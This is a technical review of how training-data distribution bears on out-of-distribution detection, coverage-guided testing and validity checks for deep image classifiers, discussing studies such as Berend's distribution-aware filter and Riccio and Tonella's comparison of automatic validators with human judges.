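# How the distribution of training data affects out-of-distribution detection and robustness in deep learning

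## Training distributions, unusual inputs and how detectors are scored

A deep learning classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and its behaviour on inputs unlike those examples is hard to predict, partly because most classifiers have no way to decline an input. An image classifier accepts any array of pixels of the right size, and one trained to recognise animals still returns the name of an animal when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a square-root function can raise an error if it receives a negative number.

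Machine learning researchers have tried to build detectors that flag such inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer. Software engineers, working largely separately, generate artificial inputs to expose a network's mistakes before release. Both groups need some description of what the network's training data covered.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which researchers assume a model's training examples come. An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from that distribution, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different one. Researchers can observe only a finite sample of the training distribution, so in experiments they count held-out images from the training dataset as ID and images from another dataset as OOD. The two datasets can overlap, which makes some of these labels wrong. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark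 for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) removed 1,203 images from one nominally OOD dataset because they overlapped with the ID data.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, under which a distribution is OOD only if almost all of its probability falls where the training distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet this condition if the training data are photographs of animals. Slightly darker photographs of animals probably would not, although their distribution also differs from that of the training data.

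Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the rule linking inputs to labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs sitting in front of grass and then tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog". Under *semantic shift*, the model receives inputs whose true class is not among its classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of a fox.

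*Label shift* is a change in how common the known classes are, while each class keeps its appearance, so $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate the problem with a medical example. During an outbreak more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead use "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, which also changes $P(Y)$ but involves new classes.

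Researchers disagree about which of these changes a detector should flag. Most OOD detection work looks only for semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, counts covariate-shifted images as ID on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog. But Yang and colleagues accept that in some high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, a model should refuse any input that differs from its training data. The choice depends on what the flag is for. In a driving system, to use the examples from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), one detector might report that a bicycle is an unknown kind of object, while another might report that night has fallen and accuracy is likely to drop.

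Four image datasets recur throughout this research.

- MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, centred on a black background.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, among them airplanes, cars, birds and cats.
- SVHN has about 600,000 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution than the other three.

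Some OOD inputs are easier to detect than others. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, *near* OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while *far* OOD datasets also look obviously different. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort OOD datasets this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. The grouping is therefore partly circular, because detectors do worse on ImageNet's near OOD images when those images were labelled "near" for being hard to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adds an "extreme" group, which tests ImageNet models on MNIST digits or small greyscale pictures of clothing.

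### Valid inputs and robustness

An unusual input can still be meaningful. Riccio and Tonella define a *valid* input as one to which a human can confidently assign one of the task's labels. A car is invalid for an animal classifier. A digit written in an unfamiliar style is valid because people can read it easily, though it may be far from anything in the training data. One of the generators in their study redrew SVHN house numbers as plain black-and-white outlines. Automatic checkers trained on the colour photographs rejected nearly all of these outlines, but people could still make out a house number in many of them.

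The software-testing literature has often equated valid inputs with in-distribution ones. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, treat inputs as valid if they follow the training distribution, and *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) lists several other studies that define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training set. This approach is convenient because a program can estimate how well an image fits the training data more easily than whether a person would recognise it. But a tester who discards every OOD image also discards legitimate images that the network gets wrong, and those may be the most useful failures to find.

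*Robustness* is how well accuracy holds up under a stated change of inputs. The change must be stated because the same networks can stay fairly accurate under one change and fail under another. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six kinds of network to label photographs of faces as male or female, and treated hair colour as an irrelevant feature. When the test faces had hair colours absent from training, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. In a second test, every hair colour appeared in training, but hair colour was correlated with the label, and the correlation changed at test time. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on hair colour. Both tests count as covariate shift under the definition above, since a face's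 correct label never depended on its hair colour.

Ordinary test accuracy did not identify the best network either. Under the second kind of shift, the network with the lowest accuracy on ID images had the second-highest accuracy on OOD images. To compare models, some researchers use *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

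### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Much of the research concerns the score. The simplest one comes from the classifier's own output. For each of its $K$ classes the network produces a number $z_i$, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

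*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, as its score. A low score suggests an OOD input. If a network with three classes produces the numbers 5, 2 and 1 for one image, the largest probability is 0.94. If it produces 2, 1.5 and 1 for a second image, the largest probability is 0.51. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first image and flags the second.

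Comparing detectors at a single threshold can mislead, because moving the threshold trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of one group that the detector identifies correctly against the share of the other group that it gets wrong. The area under the curve equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. If three ID images have unusualness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

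AUROC depends only on ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be a poor guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the AUROC for telling them from the noise was still 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, but only 0.85 for the MNIST classifier against letters in printed typefaces.

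The AUROC varied similarly for text. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper articles, it was 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) follows this convention. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the two FPR95 figures can differ considerably for the same detector, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

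Neither measure takes account of how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 80% of OOD inputs, which is an FPR95 of 20%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Of 575 alarms, 80 are right, or about 14%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches and $a$ the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, then

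$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

If 10% of the inputs were OOD, 64% of the alarms from the same detector at the same threshold would be correct. If only 1% were OOD, getting half the alarms right would require cutting false alarms from 5% of ID inputs to about 0.8%, while still detecting the same share of OOD inputs.

The problem also occurs outside OOD detection. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of tools that detect AI-generated images, applies the same formula at a prevalence of 1%. Only 13% of the alarms from a combination of several detectors would be correct, compared with 57% for a single detector with far fewer false positives. This calculation requires a known prevalence, but Krumpl and colleagues describe the inputs to a deployed model as a mixture in which the share of OOD inputs is unknown.

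Even the false-alarm rate may differ from the level the operator set. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows experimentally that a single threshold produces more false alarms in some ID classes than in others. Label shift alone can therefore raise the number of alarms, even when every input is ID.

Detecting OOD inputs is also different from preventing errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector on 27 OOD datasets by using the true ID and OOD labels in place of a score. The detector still missed some errors because classifiers also make mistakes on ID inputs. When the OOD images came from new classes, every rejection was justified because the classifier could not have been right. With other kinds of shift, the detector rejected many correct predictions.

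### Coverage-guided testing

Testers want to find a network's errors before anyone uses it, but accuracy on a held-out test set is weak evidence of how the network will handle situations the test set lacks. *Coverage-guided testing* adapts fuzzing, a method for testing ordinary software in which a tool keeps altering inputs and retains those that make the program run code it has not run before. For a neural network, the tool measures the activity of neurons, the small computing units that make up the layers, because there are no branches of code to count.

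*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical testing loop. It starts from *seeds*, images that the network already classifies correctly. The tool picks some seeds and *mutates* them by changing contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the picture. The network then classifies each mutated image. An *oracle*, the rule that supplies the expected answer, gives each mutated image its seed's label, on the assumption that a small mutation doesn't change it. If the network classifies a mutated "5" as a "6", the tool records a failure. The tool then runs a *coverage check* on the mutants that pass. If a batch of them produces new neuron activity, the tool adds the batch to the pool of seeds for later rounds.

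The oracle is reliable only if its assumption about small mutations holds. Xie and colleagues therefore allow at most one shift, scaling, shear or rotation in any chain of mutations, and they limit how much pixel values can change unless very few pixels are affected.

A *coverage criterion* measures how much of the network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised. The earliest in wide use is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input, which *DeepXplore* introduced in 2017. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed a finer measure, *k-multisection neuron coverage*. For each neuron, they divide the range between its lowest and highest outputs on the training data into $k$ equal sections. The coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.

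A toy network of four neurons receives two test images. On the training data, each neuron's output was between 0 and 1. The activation threshold is 0, and $k$ is 4.

| Neuron | Output for image A | Output for image B | Activated? | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | yes | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | yes | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 of 4 |

The two images reach a neuron coverage of 3/4, or 75%, but only 7/16, or about 44%, on k-multisection coverage, which is a finer measure.

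An output of 1.4 from neuron 2 on a third image would not raise k-multisection coverage, because 1.4 lies outside the range seen in training. Ma and colleagues call the values outside that range the corner-case region and use separate criteria for them, under which coverage rises when a test produces activity that the training data never produced. In the *DeepHunter* experiments on seven networks, average coverage of the corner-case region rose from 0.4% with the seeds to 10.8% after guided testing, and k-multisection coverage rose from 29% to 76%.

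Neuron coverage can rise because of valid images that the training data happened to lack or because of images that nobody would ever submit, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Dola and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, to sort tests generated for a 52-neuron MNIST classifier by whether they fitted the training distribution. A hundred tests that fitted gave a neuron coverage of 69%, and adding a hundred that did not raised it to 81%.

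## Sorting a network's test failures by their fit to the training data

A coverage-guided tool can find thousands of misclassified images in a single run, and someone then has to decide what to do about them. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) divided such errors by cause. Some come from a quality problem in the model, while others occur because the model had no training data like the input. On this view, these OOD errors are not the model's fault, and a tool that lists both kinds together makes the network look worse than it is.

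The argument depends on what developers can fairly expect of a network. Ordinary software usually has a specification, but as Dola and colleagues note, a neural network generally has none, and its training examples serve as one. If a network misclassifies an ordinary digit, a developer might look for a defect in its architecture or in how it learned, whereas the natural remedy for errors on inputs unlike any training image is more data.

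In practice the two causes overlap. A handwriting style that makes up one in ten thousand training images belongs to the training distribution, but a network that misreads it has also seen too few examples of it.

The argument also works better for some OOD inputs than for others. A classifier with no class for fish cannot label a fish correctly, so it makes little sense to blame the model. But mutation-based tools usually start from an image of a known class, such as a cat. If the altered image still shows a cat, the network could have given the right label and failed to. If the alteration has made the cat unrecognisable, the oracle's label is wrong and the network made no error. An OOD score may be high in both cases, so it cannot separate a real failure from a mistake by the oracle.

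Testers disagree on what a fault in a network is. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) lists several meanings, including coding errors, badly chosen training settings, mispredictions and *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small alterations designed to mislead a network. It argues that, outside security testing, correct behaviour on ID and borderline inputs matters at least as much as resistance to deliberate manipulation. This supports giving ID errors priority without ignoring other failures.

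Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define a fault as the underlying cause of mispredictions, so one fault can produce many errors. They estimate the number of faults by grouping misclassified inputs with similar features and counting each group as one fault. A tool that applies eight alterations to the same few seeds could therefore find hundreds of errors but only a handful of faults.

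### Which tests lead out of distribution

In their 2020 study, Berend and colleagues used 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and about 1.2 million test inputs. They first compared how well five OOD detection methods separated ID from OOD data. They then applied the best one to images that testing tools had generated with eight mutation operators and six coverage criteria. Finally, they sorted the errors into ID and OOD groups and retrained networks on them.

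Some operators and criteria tended to steer the tools towards OOD images, while others tended to steer them away. The share of OOD errors in a test report therefore depends partly on the tool's settings. Two testers who chose different settings could form quite different impressions of the same network.

The criteria may differ, possibly because of how they are defined. *Neuron boundary coverage*, a measure from *DeepGauge*, is the share of corner-case regions that the tests reach, where each neuron has one region above its training range and one below. *DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) accordingly associates this criterion with OOD data. The connection is loose, however, because an ordinary new photograph can push one neuron slightly past its training maximum, and a strange image can keep every neuron within its training range.

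Berend and colleagues found that taking the distribution into account in both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it. This is the best case in a study with hundreds of configurations, so it doesn't indicate the typical gain. It does show that the choice of errors can matter a good deal for at least some networks.

### A filter inside the testing loop

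*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) builds the sorting into the testing loop. The paper is a short entry in the student research competition at ICSE 2021, a software engineering conference, but it gives enough figures to check the reasoning.

The filter needs a detector and a threshold. Berend compared existing detectors on standard OOD benchmarks and chose Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on example outliers. Berend set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores and treated any new image above it as OOD, so 1% of the training images also exceed the threshold.

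The loop resembles *DeepHunter*'s, with eight mutation operators, but it uses the OOD score at two points. A correctly classified image becomes a new seed only if it increases coverage and scores as ID. If the network misclassifies an image, the score determines whether the tool counts the error as relevant to the network's task.

Filtering the seeds affects which images the loop generates, as well as the final count. Each accepted image becomes a starting point for further mutations, so an unfiltered loop can move further from the training data with every round. The filter removes OOD images from the seed pool before the loop can mutate them.

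Berend tested one network per dataset, DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10 and the much smaller LeNet-5 for MNIST. The results below cover neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage.

| Dataset | Coverage criterion | Network's answer | Cases without filter | Cases with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron | Right | 1,113 | 425 | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron | Wrong | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.44% |
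| CIFAR-10 | K-multisection | Right | 59,255 | 58,932 | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | K-multisection | Wrong | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.76% |
| MNIST | Neuron | Right | 999 | 208 | 79.18% |
| MNIST | Neuron | Wrong | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.77% |
| MNIST | K-multisection | Right | 16,370 | 16,413 | −0.26% |
| MNIST | K-multisection | Wrong | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.72% |

With neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 55.44% of the apparent failures, the figure Berend reports in the abstract. In the other three settings it removed between 8% and 13%, so most errors counted as relevant with or without it.

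Berend attributes the difference between the criteria to the finer detail of k-multisection coverage. The difference may also arise because k-multisection coverage, by definition, counts only activity within the range seen in training. Neuron coverage has no such upper limit, so an image that drives many neurons to extreme values can score well. This would not explain the results on MNIST, where the two criteria lost similar shares of errors.

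Under neuron coverage, the filter removed an even larger share of the correctly classified images. On MNIST it cut these by 79% and the errors by only 13%. If OOD images were the ones the network could not handle, one would expect the filter to remove a larger share of the errors. But the comparison is not a fair test of that idea, because the tool kept correctly classified images only if they increased coverage, and images that activate new neurons are more likely to be unusual. A fair test would also count the many correctly classified images that added no coverage, and compare error rates for all ID and all OOD images.

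The percentage reductions reflect the images that the filter rejected, its effect on later rounds, and any random variation between runs, although Berend describes each percentage as the share of cases that the filter declared OOD. The number of correctly classified MNIST images under k-multisection coverage rose by 43 with the filter, which could not have happened if the filter had only removed images from a fixed pool. The two columns must therefore come from loops that generated different images, perhaps because the filter changed the available seeds.

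### Retraining on the sorted errors

If ID errors reveal real weaknesses, retraining on them should improve the network more than retraining on a random selection of errors. Berend set aside 2,000 errors found by the testing tools as a test set and retrained the network on its original training data plus 10,000 other errors, which were either a random selection, only ID errors or only OOD errors. The network retrained with ID errors was 10.05% more accurate on the test set than the one retrained with random errors. When the added errors were all OOD, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

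The paper does not state what the fall is measured against, or whether the figures are percentage points. The original network cannot be the reference, because it misclassified every image in the test set and so its accuracy could not fall. Presumably Berend compared against another retrained network. It is also unclear how much of the OOD result comes from MNIST. The filter reduced MNIST errors by only 1,760 under the two criteria together, far short of the 10,000 needed, so the experiment either used CIFAR-10 alone or required more test generation.

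The result would be easier to interpret if the test set's mix of ID and OOD images were known. On CIFAR-10 with neuron coverage, a random selection of errors would be roughly half OOD, so one retraining set contains few OOD errors, one is about half OOD and one is entirely OOD. Accuracy falls as the OOD share rises. ID errors may be more useful for retraining, but the same pattern could appear if most of the 2,000 test images were ID, since networks usually do best on images similar to those they have just been trained on. Separate accuracies for the ID and OOD test images would help to distinguish these explanations, but Berend reports only a combined figure.

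Accuracy on generated errors is a narrow measure of robustness. The test covers the same eight kinds of alteration that produced the retraining data, and the paper gives no accuracy for ordinary held-out images or for photographs from a new source. In an example from AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems*, coverage-guided fuzzing found 2,193 defects in a model over 5,000 rounds. After retraining with altered images, the same procedure found 94, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 65.3% to 64.3%.

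AI Singapore used a single mutation strategy in that example, so the drop from 2,193 to 94 mainly shows that the model had learned to cope with one kind of change. Berend's wider set of operators is a harder test, but it also leaves out natural shifts, which were rarely tested in this field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs for neural networks and found that only two examined natural shifts and 23 used images.

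Berend's experiment was also limited to two datasets of small images, with one network design for each. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot judge how far a gain of 10.05% exceeds the usual variation between training runs. The 2020 study covered many more networks, so its scale is less of a limit, and its results also favour distribution-aware retraining.

### Mistakes in the sorting

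Everything after the filter depends on the detector, and Berend acknowledges that OOD detection has no perfect ground truth. In the testing loop, the detector has to separate altered images from their originals, and a detector that can tell one dataset from another may not be able to do this.

In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) chose their detector on the recommendation of the 2020 study. They trained versions of it on examples of naturally shifted data from three datasets. The AUROC was 0.80 for wildlife photographs from different camera traps, 0.69 and 0.70 for film reviews, and 0.77 and 0.82 for newsgroup posts. These figures are well below the 1.0 of perfect separation, though artificially altered images may be easier or harder to detect.

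A strict threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that ID and OOD scores both follow normal curves with the same spread. If the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share of OOD inputs caught} = 1 - \Phi(2.33 - d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and 2.33 marks its 99th percentile. An AUROC of 0.80 gives a $d$ of about 1.19. The filter would then catch only about 13% of OOD inputs, and the other 87% would remain among the supposedly ID errors. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, it would miss half of them.

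Real scores need not follow normal curves, and the true figures for Berend's filter could be much better. Still, the calculation shows that a threshold at the 99th percentile wrongly discards few ID errors but retains OOD errors whenever the two groups overlap. The 10,983 errors that remained for CIFAR-10 are therefore best described as errors that the detector did not score as very unusual, and they may include many images from outside the training distribution.

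Another concern is that some of the discarded errors may be valid images. Wang and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Cats are not fish*, reply that valid OOD inputs need testing too, because a system may encounter them in use. It may still make sense for a developer with limited time to inspect ID errors first, but deleting the rest is harder to justify without inspecting a sample of them, which Berend does not report doing.

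Planted faults would test the argument more directly. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* uses deliberately altered copies of a network as substitutes for real faults and checks which inputs expose the alterations. If ID errors are better evidence of faults than OOD errors, ID inputs should expose more of these planted faults than the same number of OOD inputs. Berend's experiment cannot show this because nobody knew which faults the networks had.

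### Networks trained with OOD awareness

Sorting test errors changes a network only if someone retrains it afterwards. *An empirical study on robustness of DNNs with out-of-distribution awareness* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared networks that already had some ability to recognise OOD inputs with networks that did not. The paper shares four authors with *Cats are not fish*.

Zhou and colleagues compared existing detectors, then tested them against *evasion attacks*, in which an attacker alters inputs to defeat the detector. The OOD-aware detectors performed better and were more robust to both these attacks and random noise. The researchers also compared the classifiers themselves and found that OOD awareness seldom reduced accuracy on the training or test data and made the networks more robust to noisy inputs and adversarial attacks.

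This is evidence of a benefit under two artificial changes to the input, but it doesn't show how the networks would handle natural changes, such as a different camera. A network that resists the attacks in one study may also fail against a new attack designed to get around the defence. The finding on ordinary accuracy is still useful, because few people would want a method that made a network more cautious but much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

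Berend found that retraining on OOD errors alone did serious damage. This result may differ because Outlier Exposure trains the network to respond differently to unusual images. In Berend's retraining, each altered image kept the label of its seed, so the network had to give a definite answer even where the alteration had obscured the object. Outlier Exposure instead trains a network to spread its probability across the classes when it receives an outlier. A heavily distorted image of a cat could therefore be harmful when labeled "cat" but useful when the network is trained to be uncertain about it.

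## Whether generated test images are valid: automatic checks against human judges

When a network misclassifies an altered image, the error is real only if the image still matches its label. Checking thousands of generated images by eye takes too long, so Dola and colleagues automated the check with a model of the training data. In their results, "valid" therefore means in-distribution. Riccio and Tonella later compared the same validator's results with human judgments.

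### How the validator works

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called *latent vectors*. The decoder takes one vector drawn from that distribution and produces an approximation of the image. The VAE is trained to rebuild images accurately and to keep the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so that neighbouring vectors produce similar images. A latent vector is too small to record every pixel, so the VAE can rebuild an image well only if the image shares the regularities of the training set.

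In the version that Dola and colleagues used, the decoder gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each pixel $x_i$. The *reconstruction probability* is the probability density of the original image under these values. If each pixel follows a normal distribution, its logarithm is

$$\log p(x \mid z) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log\!\left(\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\right)\right]$$

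where $z$ is the latent vector. Suppose, for illustration, that pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that the decoder expects a background pixel of an MNIST digit to be 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 0.05 lowers the sum by only 0.5. But a faint grey tint across 600 background pixels lowers it by 300, although a person would hardly notice the tint.

The validator also needs a threshold, and Dola and colleagues set it with a second dataset of images that it ought to reject. They used pictures of clothing for the MNIST validator and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN validator. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest *F-measure*,

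$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The validator's precision is the share of accepted images that are valid, and its recall is the share of valid images that it accepts. The best F-measure, which combines the two, was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. Dola and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 classifiers, because density models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to SVHN digits than to CIFAR-10's own images.

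These F-measures show that the validators can tell digits from clothes or animals. The generated tests are altered digits, which is a harder case.

### Tests from three existing tools

Dola and colleagues applied the validators to tests that three tools generated for eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on SVHN. DeepXplore alters a seed image by *gradient ascent*, taking small steps in the direction that most increases an objective. This objective increases with neuron coverage and with disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. DLFuzz works similarly but needs only one network, and it is designed to keep the new image close to the seed. DeepConcolic adapts a method from ordinary software testing that combines symbolic analysis of a program with actual runs.

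On average, 42% of the tests were invalid, but the share varied widely, so this average depends heavily on which tools and settings are included. Over 90% of DeepXplore's MNIST tests were invalid for every network when it covered part of the digit with a small patch, but under 1% were invalid when it blacked out small squares. For DLFuzz, the invalid share was between 36% and 46% for three of the MNIST networks, under 1% for the fourth, and between 9% and 20% for the SVHN networks. The validators rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

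Dola and colleagues then measured four kinds of coverage separately for the valid and invalid tests. With eight networks and three tools, this gave 96 comparisons. The invalid tests had equal or higher coverage in 72% of them. However, 32 of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so the invalid tests could not have lower coverage. In the other 64, the invalid tests had equal or higher coverage 38 times, or 59%. This happened in 27 of the 32 comparisons for DeepXplore and 11 of the 32 for DLFuzz, and five of those 11 were ties at zero.

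The groups of valid and invalid tests also differed in size, and a larger set of tests usually covers more. For the MNIST network where under 1% of DLFuzz tests were invalid, the invalid tests reached 1.6% k-multisection coverage, compared with 47.5% for the valid tests. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of which kind of test raises coverage more efficiently, but they do confirm that tests unlike the training data can reach high coverage.

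### A generator that includes the density

Filtering out invalid tests afterwards wastes the time spent making them. Dola and colleagues instead added the VAE's estimate to the objective that the testing tool maximises:

$$J(x) = J_{\text{test}}(x) + \lambda\, p(x \mid z)$$

Here $J_{\text{test}}$ is DeepXplore's original objective, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the density term. For each seed, the generator repeatedly encodes the current image, draws a latent vector, computes the reconstruction probability and changes the pixels slightly to increase $J$. It stops when the networks' predictions for the image differ and the reconstruction probability is above the threshold, or after 30 steps.

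From 200 seeds per network, the new generator produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, according to the paper's text. The counts in its run-time table, 191 and 36, give a slightly lower MNIST ratio of 5.3. Most of the MNIST gain came from three networks on which DeepXplore had found only seven valid tests in total. On the fourth network, the count rose from 29 to 52. Across both datasets, the average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

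The same VAE guided the generator and checked its output, so a higher pass rate was to be expected. The experiment shows that the search can produce images that pass the validator and still find errors, but it doesn't show that people would find the images more readable.

Dola and colleagues repeated the check on the three existing tools with another density model, PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. It separated the reference datasets about as well as the VAE, with F-measures of 0.99 and 0.92. But it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, including those for the network on which the VAE had rejected under 1%. On SVHN it rejected over 60% of DLFuzz's tests, while the VAE rejected at most 20%. It rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did, and both models rejected every DeepConcolic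 test.

This may be because digits and clothes are so different that many thresholds separate them well. Altered digits can fall between the two groups, where whether they are classified as valid depends on the exact threshold.

### Comparison with human judges

Riccio and Tonella tested five test image generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training set. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector outline, moves the points that control the outline's shape, and redraws the digit.

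They used two validators. One was the VAE validator of Dola and colleagues, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. The other was SelfOracle, developed for self-driving systems. SelfOracle also uses a VAE but needs no second dataset, because it fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those errors, here 0.01%, would exceed it.

They also recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either picked the class it showed or said it showed none of the classes. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of human-validated images that still showed the seed's class.

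| Dataset | Generator | Valid: DAIV | Valid: SelfOracle | Valid: people | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
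| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

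On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. Both averages give the three datasets equal weight, although ImageNet contributed only 20 images per generator and the other two contributed 100.

An agreement of 78% is not high here, because people accepted most of the images. Across the 914 images on which both judges agreed, accepting every image would have matched people 90% of the time. DAIV matched them 70% of the time and SelfOracle 81%, so by this measure both were worse than no filter. People rejected 95 of these images, of which DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the images that each validator rejected were readable to people.

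The causes of disagreement differ by dataset. MNIST digits always have a black background, so both VAEs rebuild an image badly if its background is slightly grey. Many of DeepXplore's and DLFuzz's images have this flaw, which people ignored. Both validators also accepted 18 of DeepXplore's MNIST images that people rejected. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and a nearly uniform image may be easy to rebuild.

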